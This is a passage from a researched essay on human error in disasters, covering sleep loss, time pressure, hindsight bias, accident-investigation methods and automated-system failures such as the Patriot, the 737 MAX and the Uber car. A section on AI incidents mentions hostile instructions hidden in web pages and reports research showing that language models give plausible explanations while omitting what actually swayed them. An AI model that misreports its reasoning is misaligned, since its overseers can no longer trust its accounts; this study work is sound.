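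*Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* reports that studies of logical reasoning and complex decisions have typically found little effect from sleep loss. But tired people do worse when they have to learn from the results of their choices. In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, people draw cards from several decks and must learn from their wins and losses which decks pay best in the long run. People who have missed sleep are slower to move to the better decks.

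Paul Whitney and colleagues tested this kind of learning more directly in 2015. They kept 13 people awake for 62 hours and let 13 others sleep normally. Everyone saw a series of numbers and had to learn from feedback which ones to respond to. Partway through, the experimenters swapped the right and wrong numbers without warning. The rested group soon adapted, but the sleepless group almost completely failed to, even after dozens more numbers. Their bodies also reacted less to the feedback, as measured by the electrical conductance of their skin. Whitney and colleagues called this "feedback blunting".

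The experiment was small and the sleep loss extreme. Nothing suggests that anyone at the controls in the five disasters had been awake for close to 62 hours. But *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people used negative feedback less well after only eight hours of deprivation, before their alertness had consistently declined. If that result holds up, a crew could feel alert and still be slow to respond to evidence that their plan was failing.

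Sleep loss can change how people use information without making them more reckless. In *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, people who had missed a night's sleep relied less on the information needed to find the best option when choosing between possible gains, and more on information that was enough to find an acceptable one. They were as willing to take risks as before and took no longer to decide.

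Many professionals work for weeks on too little sleep rather than missing whole nights. According to *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, researchers know relatively little about how this affects the way people revise their beliefs as evidence arrives. The paper reports that rewards influenced this process more when people were short of sleep. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026) found that a short sleep after total deprivation only partly reversed the changes in people's decision-making, so a brief rest before a difficult shift may not be enough.

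The review *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults* reports that fatigue impairs sustained attention most when the task is dull, and that tired people fall back on habit. Both effects are dangerous on quiet night shifts, where operators have little to do for hours and then need to notice one unusual reading. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened at night, but that alone does not show that fatigue contributed.

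### Time pressure

People usually make more mistakes when they decide quickly. The most widely used explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to psychology in 1978. Suppose a radar operator has to decide whether an aircraft is hostile or harmless. Each new piece of evidence moves a running total up towards "hostile" or down towards "harmless". The total starts at zero, and he decides when it reaches a boundary, at +a for "hostile" or −a for "harmless". On average the evidence moves the total towards the right answer at a rate v, called the drift. Random noise of strength s also pushes it up and down, so it sometimes reaches the wrong boundary first.

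The model gives exact formulas for how often he is right and how long he takes on average:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

A hurried operator lowers the boundary, settling for less evidence. The following results assume that v and s both equal 1.

| Boundary a | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.93 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |

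Halving the boundary from 1 to 0.5 cuts the decision time by 70 per cent but more than doubles the errors. An operator who doubles it from 1 to 2 takes two and a half times as long and makes about one-sixth as many errors. The unit of time is arbitrary, but the proportions show why even a little extra time can be valuable before an irreversible decision.

The model also distinguishes haste from fatigue. If the boundary stays at 1 but the drift falls by half, because the operator gets less from the same evidence, the error rate again rises to 27 per cent. But his mean decision time rises from 0.76 to 0.92, while the hurried operator's falls to 0.23. Ratcliff and Hans Van Dongen fitted the model to sleep-deprived people in 2009 and found that their drift had fallen. *The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss*, a review, likewise describes tired people as slower, more variable and less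 accurate. More time helps a hurried person by letting them raise the boundary, but a tired person may already be taking longer and still doing worse.

In the model, an operator who expects an attack starts with his total already part of the way to "hostile". If the boundary is 1 and he starts halfway there, he calls a harmless aircraft hostile 36 per cent of the time instead of 12, but misses 3 per cent of hostile aircraft instead of 12. If he is also in a hurry, so that the boundary is 0.5, and again starts halfway there, his false alarms rise to 54 per cent, although the evidence is as good as before. A head start is reasonable if attacks are common, but harmful if the operator has overestimated how common they are.

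Ratcliff and others have tested the model mainly on simple decisions that take a second or two, such as whether most of the dots in a cloud are drifting left or right. When experimenters ask for speed, people become faster and less accurate, and a lower boundary accounts for much of the change. In larger decisions, the evidence may not arrive at a steady rate, and a captain can seek better information instead of waiting for it, for example by asking someone to read a display again. The formulas illustrate the trade-off between speed and accuracy, but we cannot use them to calculate the error rate of a warship's crew.

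On longer decisions, people under time pressure also change their method. In a 1988 study by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, people had either 25 or 15 seconds to choose between gambles. With 25 seconds, they worked faster and became slightly more selective about what they looked at, and with 15 they also switched from assessing each gamble as a whole to comparing all the gambles on one feature at a time. In computer simulations, some simple rules like this did better under severe time pressure than a full calculation that ran out of time, so using less information can be a sensible response to a deadline.

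### Experts who decide quickly

The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced people often decide well without comparing options. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed 26 American fire crew commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult fires they had fought. The researchers identified 156 decisions, and in about 80 per cent of them the commander had recognised the kind of situation and known at once what to do.

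In Klein's model of recognition-primed decision-making, a fire commander matches what he sees to a type of fire he knows, and the match brings to mind what to watch for, what to expect next and a usual response. He imagines carrying out the response and adjusts it if he foresees a problem. If he cannot fix the problem, he moves to the next idea. He takes the first plan that seems workable rather than looking for the best of several. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, contrast this with the textbook method, in which a person lists every option, scores each on several weighted criteria and picks the highest total. They consider the textbook method unrealistic for quick decisions.

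Keinan's students and Klein's commanders both stopped before considering every option, but only the students did badly as a result. This is probably because an expert's first idea is usually good. In 1995 Klein and colleagues asked chess players to think aloud, and the first moves the players considered were much better than random legal moves.

Klein's evidence comes from commanders describing their decisions from memory, and they may have forgotten options they considered only briefly. The interviews show how experts decide, but not how often quick recognition led to the wrong action.

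Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein for several years to find out where they disagreed. In 2009 they concluded that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough time to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. Fire commanders usually meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is correct, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

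Many irreversible decisions fail the second condition. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the water is working, and he may attend hundreds of fires. A naval officer may serve for decades without facing a real air attack, so most of what he knows about attackers comes from exercises. Those can teach him only the patterns their designers thought to include, which may not include the one he eventually meets. He may have deep experience of ships and radar, but it gives him little reason to trust a feeling that a particular aircraft is about to attack.

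### The Navy's research after the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The programme was also a response to the 1987 attack on USS Stark, so its researchers had to explain both a failure to recognise a real threat and a false alarm. They studied officers in simulators of a warship's combat information centre and tested new displays and training.

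The officers worked much as Klein's fire commanders did. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites an analysis in which 87 per cent of the exchanges of information about the situation involved matching events to familiar patterns, and only 12 per cent involved building a new explanation. The officers chose actions by recognising a suitable tactic from the rules of engagement 94 per cent of the time.

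But a few readings are rarely enough for a reliable match. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that an officer with complete data would use about 12 kinds of information to judge an aircraft. Officers generally regard aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and those below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many fly in between, as Iran Air 655 was doing when the missiles hit it.

In early tests with existing displays, experienced officers made errors very like those on the Vincennes. They mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the exercise, regardless of new information. The officers were not under fire, so such errors can occur without fear of death. A heavy load of ambiguous information and too little time seem to be enough to cause them.

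Morrison and colleagues designed a display so that users had to remember less. It showed each aircraft's past height and distance as a picture, and listed the assumptions behind the current assessment and the evidence for and against it. A later version added an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Eight expert teams tried the first version in simulated peacekeeping missions. Each team completed two scenarios with the display and two without it, in a varied order, so the researchers could compare each team's performance under both conditions.

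With the display, the teams identified more of the important aircraft early and midway through the scenarios, but not near the end, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They also took more of the required defensive actions in time and spent less effort exchanging basic data. They issued about as many warnings as before. These gains are useful, but they don't establish that the teams made fewer false alarms. The officers thought the list of evidence would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but the researchers did not report a count of such attacks.

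Other TADMUS researchers concentrated on training. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed a test of six five-person teams at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Four of the teams learned to watch for overloaded colleagues and offer help before anyone asked. In some teams, the officer in charge also regularly told everyone how he saw the situation. Green concluded that the training had worked but could not establish that the more stressful scenarios had affected performance. With so few teams, he could easily have missed a real effect. If the officer's view of the situation is wrong, regular summaries may lead the whole team to adopt it.

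The last experiment in the TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress) programme combined the display with training. According to Johnston, Paris and Smith in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, the full training would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so the researchers shortened it to about five and a half. They kept the lessons on decisions and teamwork but did not prioritise stress management.

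*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports on 96 officers in 16 teams, eight with the display and the training and eight with neither. Raters who did not know which teams had been trained scored those teams higher on exchanging information, communicating and showing leadership. Calculated from the published statistics, the difference in exchanging information is about two standard deviations, very large compared with the effects of stress in the laboratory. Some of it may come from extra practice as a team, because the trained teams took part for two days and the others for one. The researchers also could not assign officers to the groups at random.

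The evidence on the decisions themselves is harder to interpret. Johnston and colleagues calculated an efficiency score for each person:

efficiency = (team performance − perceived workload) / √2

Both quantities are in standard deviations. The two officers who used the display averaged 0.20 in the trained teams, and officers in the same posts averaged −0.32 in the other teams. But the score can rise without better decisions. If performance stays the same and the officers feel one standard deviation less burdened, it rises by 0.71, which is more than the 0.52 difference between the groups.

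The trained teams' advantage also came mostly from actions that were correct but late. On those, the trained teams averaged 0.14 and the other teams −0.18, while the two groups scored almost equally on actions taken in time. Johnston and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the trained teams were more deliberate. Deliberation is valuable when a crew might fire on an airliner by mistake, but it may delay a correct defence against a missile until too late to save the ship.

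## Whether "human error" explains an accident

Experiments on stress, fatigue and haste help explain why people make errors, but they do not show how much those errors contribute to an accident. People often claim that human error causes most accidents. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of 60 years of research, gives the usual range as 50 to 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry. It adds that people use such figures to justify replacing humans with automation. However, most of the figures measure something narrower than what caused the accidents.

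### Where the percentages come from

One of the oldest estimates of how often unsafe acts cause accidents comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931, he published a study of about 75,000 industrial accidents in which he attributed 88 per cent to unsafe acts and 10 per cent to unsafe conditions, and considered the rest unpreventable. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, objects that the data came from insurance claims and plant owners' records, which rarely included causes. Heinrich also allowed each accident only one kind of cause, a person or a machine. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the original reports blamed workers in 73 per cent of cases, and Heinrich moved another 15 per cent into that category.

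The results differ when a study can count several causes for the same accident. Manuele cites a study of 91,773 injuries in Pennsylvania in 1953, in which unsafe acts played a part in 93 per cent of the non-fatal cases and hazardous physical conditions in 92 per cent. Quoting only one of these figures could make either the workers or the physical conditions seem mainly to blame.

The best-known modern figure is for road crashes and comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a short paper by NHTSA, the American road safety agency. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and normally gave each one a single "critical reason", often the last failure before the crash. They assigned it to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes. If a driver on a badly lit road, in a car with worn tyres, brakes half a second late and crashes, the crash counts towards the 94 per cent, even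 though better lighting or new tyres might have prevented it. The investigators also checked vehicles mainly by looking at them from outside, so they could have missed many mechanical faults.

NHTSA warned in the paper that the critical reason should not be read as the cause of the crash. But according to Visual Expert, NHTSA's website later stated that human error was behind 94 per cent of serious crashes and used this to argue for automated vehicles. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the separate federal agency that investigates transport accidents, disputed the figure in a 2022 Streetsblog interview, *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’*.

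Any search for causes has to stop somewhere, and *Unreliable numbers*, an article on errors in using computers, says it typically stops at a human operator. Rasmussen (1999) notes that analysts usually find the "root cause" in someone directly involved, such as a pilot or a train driver. At Chernobyl, the last human action before the explosion was pressing the shutdown button, which would have been the safe thing to do in a reactor with sound control rods.

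Some official investigators look beyond human error. *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports*, which covers 1996 to 2003, found that investigators blamed human error more often than any other single factor. Many of their reports also mentioned management and regulation, but more often as contributing factors than as probable causes.

### Looking beyond the operator

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that two properties together make some accidents inevitable. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little slack for recovery. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department rarely spreads before someone fixes it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly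 simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so sooner or later several small faults will combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one makes the system more complex. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

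The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 2001 that even Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, did not fit the theory well. The fault was foreseeable, given the earlier incident at Davis-Besse and the memos engineers wrote about it, and better management could have prevented the accident. Perrow later accepted that ordinary bad management, rather than complexity, caused most of the other famous disasters of the 1980s.

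James Reason's model of latent conditions leaves more room for prevention than Perrow's, in which the fatal combination of failures is unforeseeable. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes must line up for an accident to happen. In a passage that Manuele quotes, he traces these weaknesses to decisions by governments, regulators, manufacturers, designers and managers, and says that they may be present for years before they do harm. On this view, an organisation can look for the holes and close them in advance.

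Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel question the word "error" because they regard it as a judgment people make once they know the outcome. Dekker contrasts an "old view", in which error causes accidents and investigators can stop once they find one, with a "new view", in which error is a symptom and investigators should start there, by finding out why the action made sense to the person at the time. Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001) advise dropping the term and studying how human performance varies. The same habits can produce good or bad results. On the Vincennes, for example, Scott Lustig passed on a colleague's report without checking it, which officers do many times a day, usually without harm.

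The best evidence for looking at what causes an error is older than any of these theories. In 1942 the US Army Air Force hired a psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, to study the B-17 bomber, which had crash-landed unusually often. Read and colleagues describe how he discovered that the switches for the wing flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots busy with a landing were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. The errors, which Reason would call slips, virtually disappeared without any need to replace the pilots.

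### Fischhoff's experiments

Critics of the word "error" rely heavily on research into hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgment. The details below are from the 2003 reprint.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described a British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The campaign had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group was not told how the campaign ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different one of these outcomes as true, so three of these groups were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on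 the passage.

Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent, the largest shift. Fischhoff ran the test six times with four different events, and in all 24 comparisons students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. At that rate, an outcome that would have seemed 20 per cent likely beforehand (odds of 1 to 4) seems afterwards to have been about 33 per cent likely (2 to 4).

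Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. In the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. One set of students rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they had read of a British victory, but 4.1 if they had read of a Gurkha victory.

In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome but had to answer as if they did not know it. They still gave that outcome 9.2 points more on average than people who did not know it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known what happened. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. Readers of an accident report are in much the same position when they judge what a crew should have expected.

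FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures among later attempts to repeat the work. The successful attempt had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a smaller average effect of 0.39, so the bias is probably real but moderate.

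People can change their minds after an accident without being biased. Fischhoff pointed out that someone who has seen several similar events can properly learn from the latest one. After the Chernobyl explosion, engineers were right to raise their estimate of the danger from the control rods, but it would be a mistake to assume that the operators could have made the same estimate the day before.

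### One decision, analysed step by step

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, everyone from an operator to a regulator controls something below them and relies on feedback to know its state. Accidents happen when someone is wrong about that state, or when nobody enforces a limit that would have kept the system safe. Her method for investigating accidents is called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory).

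For example, an analyst studying Edward Frederick's decision to cut back the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island begins with the hazard, fuel overheating for lack of water. The analyst then states the limit that should have prevented it, that nobody reduces emergency cooling until they know water covers the core. Finally, the analyst lists the people who could have enforced that limit, and asks what each did and what might have corrected them.

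| People in control | What they did or failed to do | What could have corrected them |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Cut the injection because the pressurizer level was high | A gauge for the water in the reactor vessel |
| Metropolitan Edison's managers | Let staff run the plant with a relief pipe that was always hot | A light showing the valve's actual position |
| Babcock & Wilcox's managers | Sent customers no new instruction after Davis-Besse | An answer to Donald Hallman's question about longer injection |
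| The regulator | Did not pass on the warning in its own internal memo | An office that studied incidents at all plants |

The analyst then looks for flaws that run through the whole structure. One was the mistaken belief about the pressurizer level, which the operators shared with the people who wrote their procedures and with designers at another manufacturer. Another was that the engineers who knew the belief was wrong had no reliable way to tell the operators.

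The last step is to recommend changes. The analysis supports changing the instruments, the written procedures and the sharing of incident reports, and the authorities reformed all three after the accident. If investigators had examined only Frederick's actions, they might have recommended retraining or replacing him, and the next operator would have had the same gauges and instructions.

The method does not show how much each failure mattered, so the table gives a manager's failure to answer a memo the same weight as the decision to cut the flow. It also does not remove hindsight bias, and may only move it higher up the organisation. Hallman's question stands out now because a reactor melted, but Bruce Karrasch, who never properly answered it, could not have known in 1978 that this would happen. If it is unfair to judge Frederick by what he could not have known, the same is true of Karrasch.

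### Objections to blaming the system

Some critics fear that blaming the system excuses recklessness, since almost any conduct is understandable given its background. The usual reply is that explaining an action is different from judging it. *Why digital health fails silently*, an article on medical software, argues that systems should be held accountable but that this does not remove professional responsibility. That is reasonable, but it does not settle where the responsibility begins.

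Another objection is that a long list of causes makes it unclear what anyone should do. Reason came to share this worry, and wrote in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that attention might have shifted too far towards causes remote in time and place from the accident. Investigators can always trace a decision back to a budget, a law or a national culture, but the people running a plant can't change most of these. Organisations with and without accidents also share these remote conditions, so the conditions don't explain well why one plant had a disaster and its neighbour did not.

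Defenders of system explanations answer that most investigators make the opposite mistake. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* contends that management failings are perhaps the most important to fix, but also the most likely to be missing from accident reports. Companies then fix one symptom after another while the underlying problem remains. Manuele examined more than 1,700 incident reports and considered the information on causes inadequate in about 80 per cent of them. This finding supports the complaint about shallow inquiries, but it weakens his own conclusion that 85 per cent of problems come from the system and 15 per cent from the worker, a rule credited to the management expert W. Edwards Deming. The rule splits causes into two exclusive groups, as Heinrich did, and reports with so little information on causes can hardly confirm that split.

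System explanations may also be impossible to refute. Read and colleagues write that in systems thinking, accidents "cannot be attributed to the behaviour of an individual component". If this claim is true by definition, no evidence could count against it. Every large organisation has some bad procedures, so an investigator who looks for them after an accident will find them.

Whether human error explains an accident can be tested by changing the system while keeping the same people, or by changing the people while keeping the system. Chapanis ran the first kind of test when he changed the B-17's controls. The second happened by chance when different crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island faced a stuck valve and both cut the injection of cooling water. But individuals sometimes made a difference, as David Carlson did on USS Sides and Brian Mehler did at Three Mile Island. Conditions can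 therefore make an error likely without making it certain, and how likely varies from case to case.

### Just culture

"Just culture" is an attempt to separate honest errors from recklessness. Its premise is that people will report their mistakes only if they do not expect punishment, but that an organisation which tolerates everything will lose the trust of its careful staff. European Union law adopted it for aviation in 2014. Under that law, employers may not punish staff for actions that match their training and experience, but the protection does not cover gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts.

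Reason recommended a series of questions for deciding whether someone deserves blame for an action. Did the person intend harm? Were they under the influence of drink or drugs? Did they knowingly break a rule, and if so, was the rule workable? The last main question, known as the substitution test, is whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, there is little point in blaming the individual.

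Frederick passes the test, because the Davis-Besse crew did the same thing. Anatoly Dyatlov lowered the power level for the Chernobyl test without a review, and nobody knows whether another engineer in his post would have stopped. Comparing people with their peers also fails to detect a dangerous habit shared by a whole workforce, because every member passes. The staff at Three Mile Island, for example, would have passed for running the plant with a hot relief pipe.

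Dekker's main criticism is that someone still has to decide which errors deserve blame, usually after learning how badly things turned out. The Vincennes case supports him, because three senior officers read the same evidence and disagreed about whether Lustig deserved censure, although none disputed that he had failed to look at his display.

### The moral crumple zone

Automation makes it harder to decide who is responsible for an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what happened. According to Memex's *This morning’s Observer column*, her examples include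 the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

An Uber car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if necessary, but was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named her distraction in the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to guard against the inattention that is common when people supervise automation. Uber's engineers had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when their own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

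The criminal case against Vasquez fits Elish's idea well, although Vasquez bore some of the blame and the investigators spread it more widely. Three Mile Island fits less well, because the operators had complete control of the pumps, the automatic injection was working, and both official inquiries criticised the industry as well as the crew. Chernobyl may be the clearest example among the five disasters, even though a person pressed the button. Blaming the operators protected the reactor's reputation until INSAG revised its account in 1992.

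### Investigating accidents that involve AI

Investigators cannot take testimony from an AI system, so they need a record of its inputs and actions. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to record its sensor readings and decisions. Roel Dobbe argued in 2022 that Leveson's approach also suits AI, because harm often comes from how software, users and organisations interact and may not be visible in the software alone.

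In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan extend this work to AI agents, which are language models (systems trained to predict text) connected to tools so that they can take actions. They divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups: factors in how developers built the system, such as its training data; circumstances, such as a hostile instruction hidden in a web page; and failures in the agent's own processing, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, technical documentation and details of the tools. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain this material because they rely mostly on news reports.

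Investigators of an AI accident can rerun the model many times, changing one thing at a time, if the developer has kept the exact version and its inputs and will share them. Nobody could put Frederick back in front of the same panel with a different gauge. Rerunning the model would show which conditions matter and how often it makes the same error, a rate that is missing for all five disasters. An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these tests. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can give plausible reasons for an answer while leaving out the hint that swayed them.

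### What replacing the person would change

*Safer Systems* lists automation, training and better design as the three traditional remedies for human error, and argues that all three treat a complex problem as a simple one. If the cause of an accident lies in the system, replacing the person doesn't remove it. At Chernobyl, an automatic shutdown would have used the same faulty rods. Over Sakhalin, a machine ordered to destroy Flight 007 if it crossed the border could have fired as soon as the aircraft re-entered Soviet airspace, about nine minutes before the fighter pilot did. At Tenerife, however, a different captain might have stopped when his flight engineer asked about the Pan Am aircraft, so who was captain probably did matter.

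The road crashes behind the 94 per cent figure give a rough idea of how many crashes replacing human drivers might prevent. In 2020 Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, re-examined more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey and estimated that only about a third resulted purely from drivers failing to notice something or being incapacitated, for example by drink or sleep. Automated cars with good sensors should avoid those. Many of the rest involved choices such as driving too fast for the conditions, and an automated car would avoid these only if its developers had put safety ahead of speed and the passengers' wishes. Companies in the industry objected that they already program their cars to obey the speed limit. That would raise the share of crashes prevented, but the result would still depend on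 priorities that people set long before the car is on the road.

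## How automated systems have handled similar decisions

Automated systems already make decisions like those in the five disasters. They identify approaching objects, respond to instrument readings and act within seconds to prevent collisions. Most are conventional automation, which follows fixed rules or uses a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort objects into categories. Some have killed people through errors that an alert person would probably have avoided, and others have rescued people who could no longer save themselves.

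### Patriot missile batteries, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot crews work in much more crowded air. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for over 35 years, warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode.

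On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The aircraft also failed to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery could not try a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used because nobody had loaded it.

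The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and could have held their fire. If they had, the British inquiry thought, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado once it changed course. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Some of this crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about other aircraft in the area. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry also found that they had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes.

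Eleven days later Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Hawley, commanders had responded to the first accident by keeping launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker found White's aircraft instead of a ballistic missile.

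The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different sequence from the official summary. In that account, two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for a missile, each site's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. If the official account is right, the operators treated repeated errors as independent confirmation, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done.

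The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shots amount to roughly one error per 20,000 sorties, but they make up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. When real missiles are so rare, a classifier can be right about nearly every aircraft and still be wrong about many of the objects it labels as missiles.

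The board recommended giving operators more control. Pilots had begun to fear the system. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people aboard died, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle, which can make an aircraft stall.

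Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) found that the software's only source of data on the Lion Air flight was a faulty sensor. According to The Independent, the sensor was second-hand and nobody had tested it properly before installing it. ENA (2022), Ethiopia's state news agency, reported that the sensor on the Ethiopian flight failed immediately after take-off. America's National Transportation Safety Board thought that a bird had probably broken off the sensor's vane. In both cases the software acted on a false reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

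The pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control column, but MCAS would start again a few seconds later. They could also cut power to the motor MCAS was using. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely with the help of a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. The next crew countered the software more than 20 times without cutting the power. Their manuals did not mention MCAS.

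The Ethiopian crew did cut the power. By then they were flying too fast to turn the manual wheel that could have raised the nose, and after they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. The French accident investigation agency, BEA (2023), accepts the conclusions about MCAS in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. It also reports that regulators required airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions on the fault but did not require formal training. The crew may well have made mistakes, but the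 design left them very little time to respond.

Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, and only once. Suppose that each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that reads one sensor will act on false data at that rate. If it needs both, and they fail independently, this will happen at most once in 10 billion flights. MCAS will be unavailable on about one flight in 50,000 because the sensors disagree, but pilots can fly safely without it.

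### The Uber test car

The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the classifications it made instead.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
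|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
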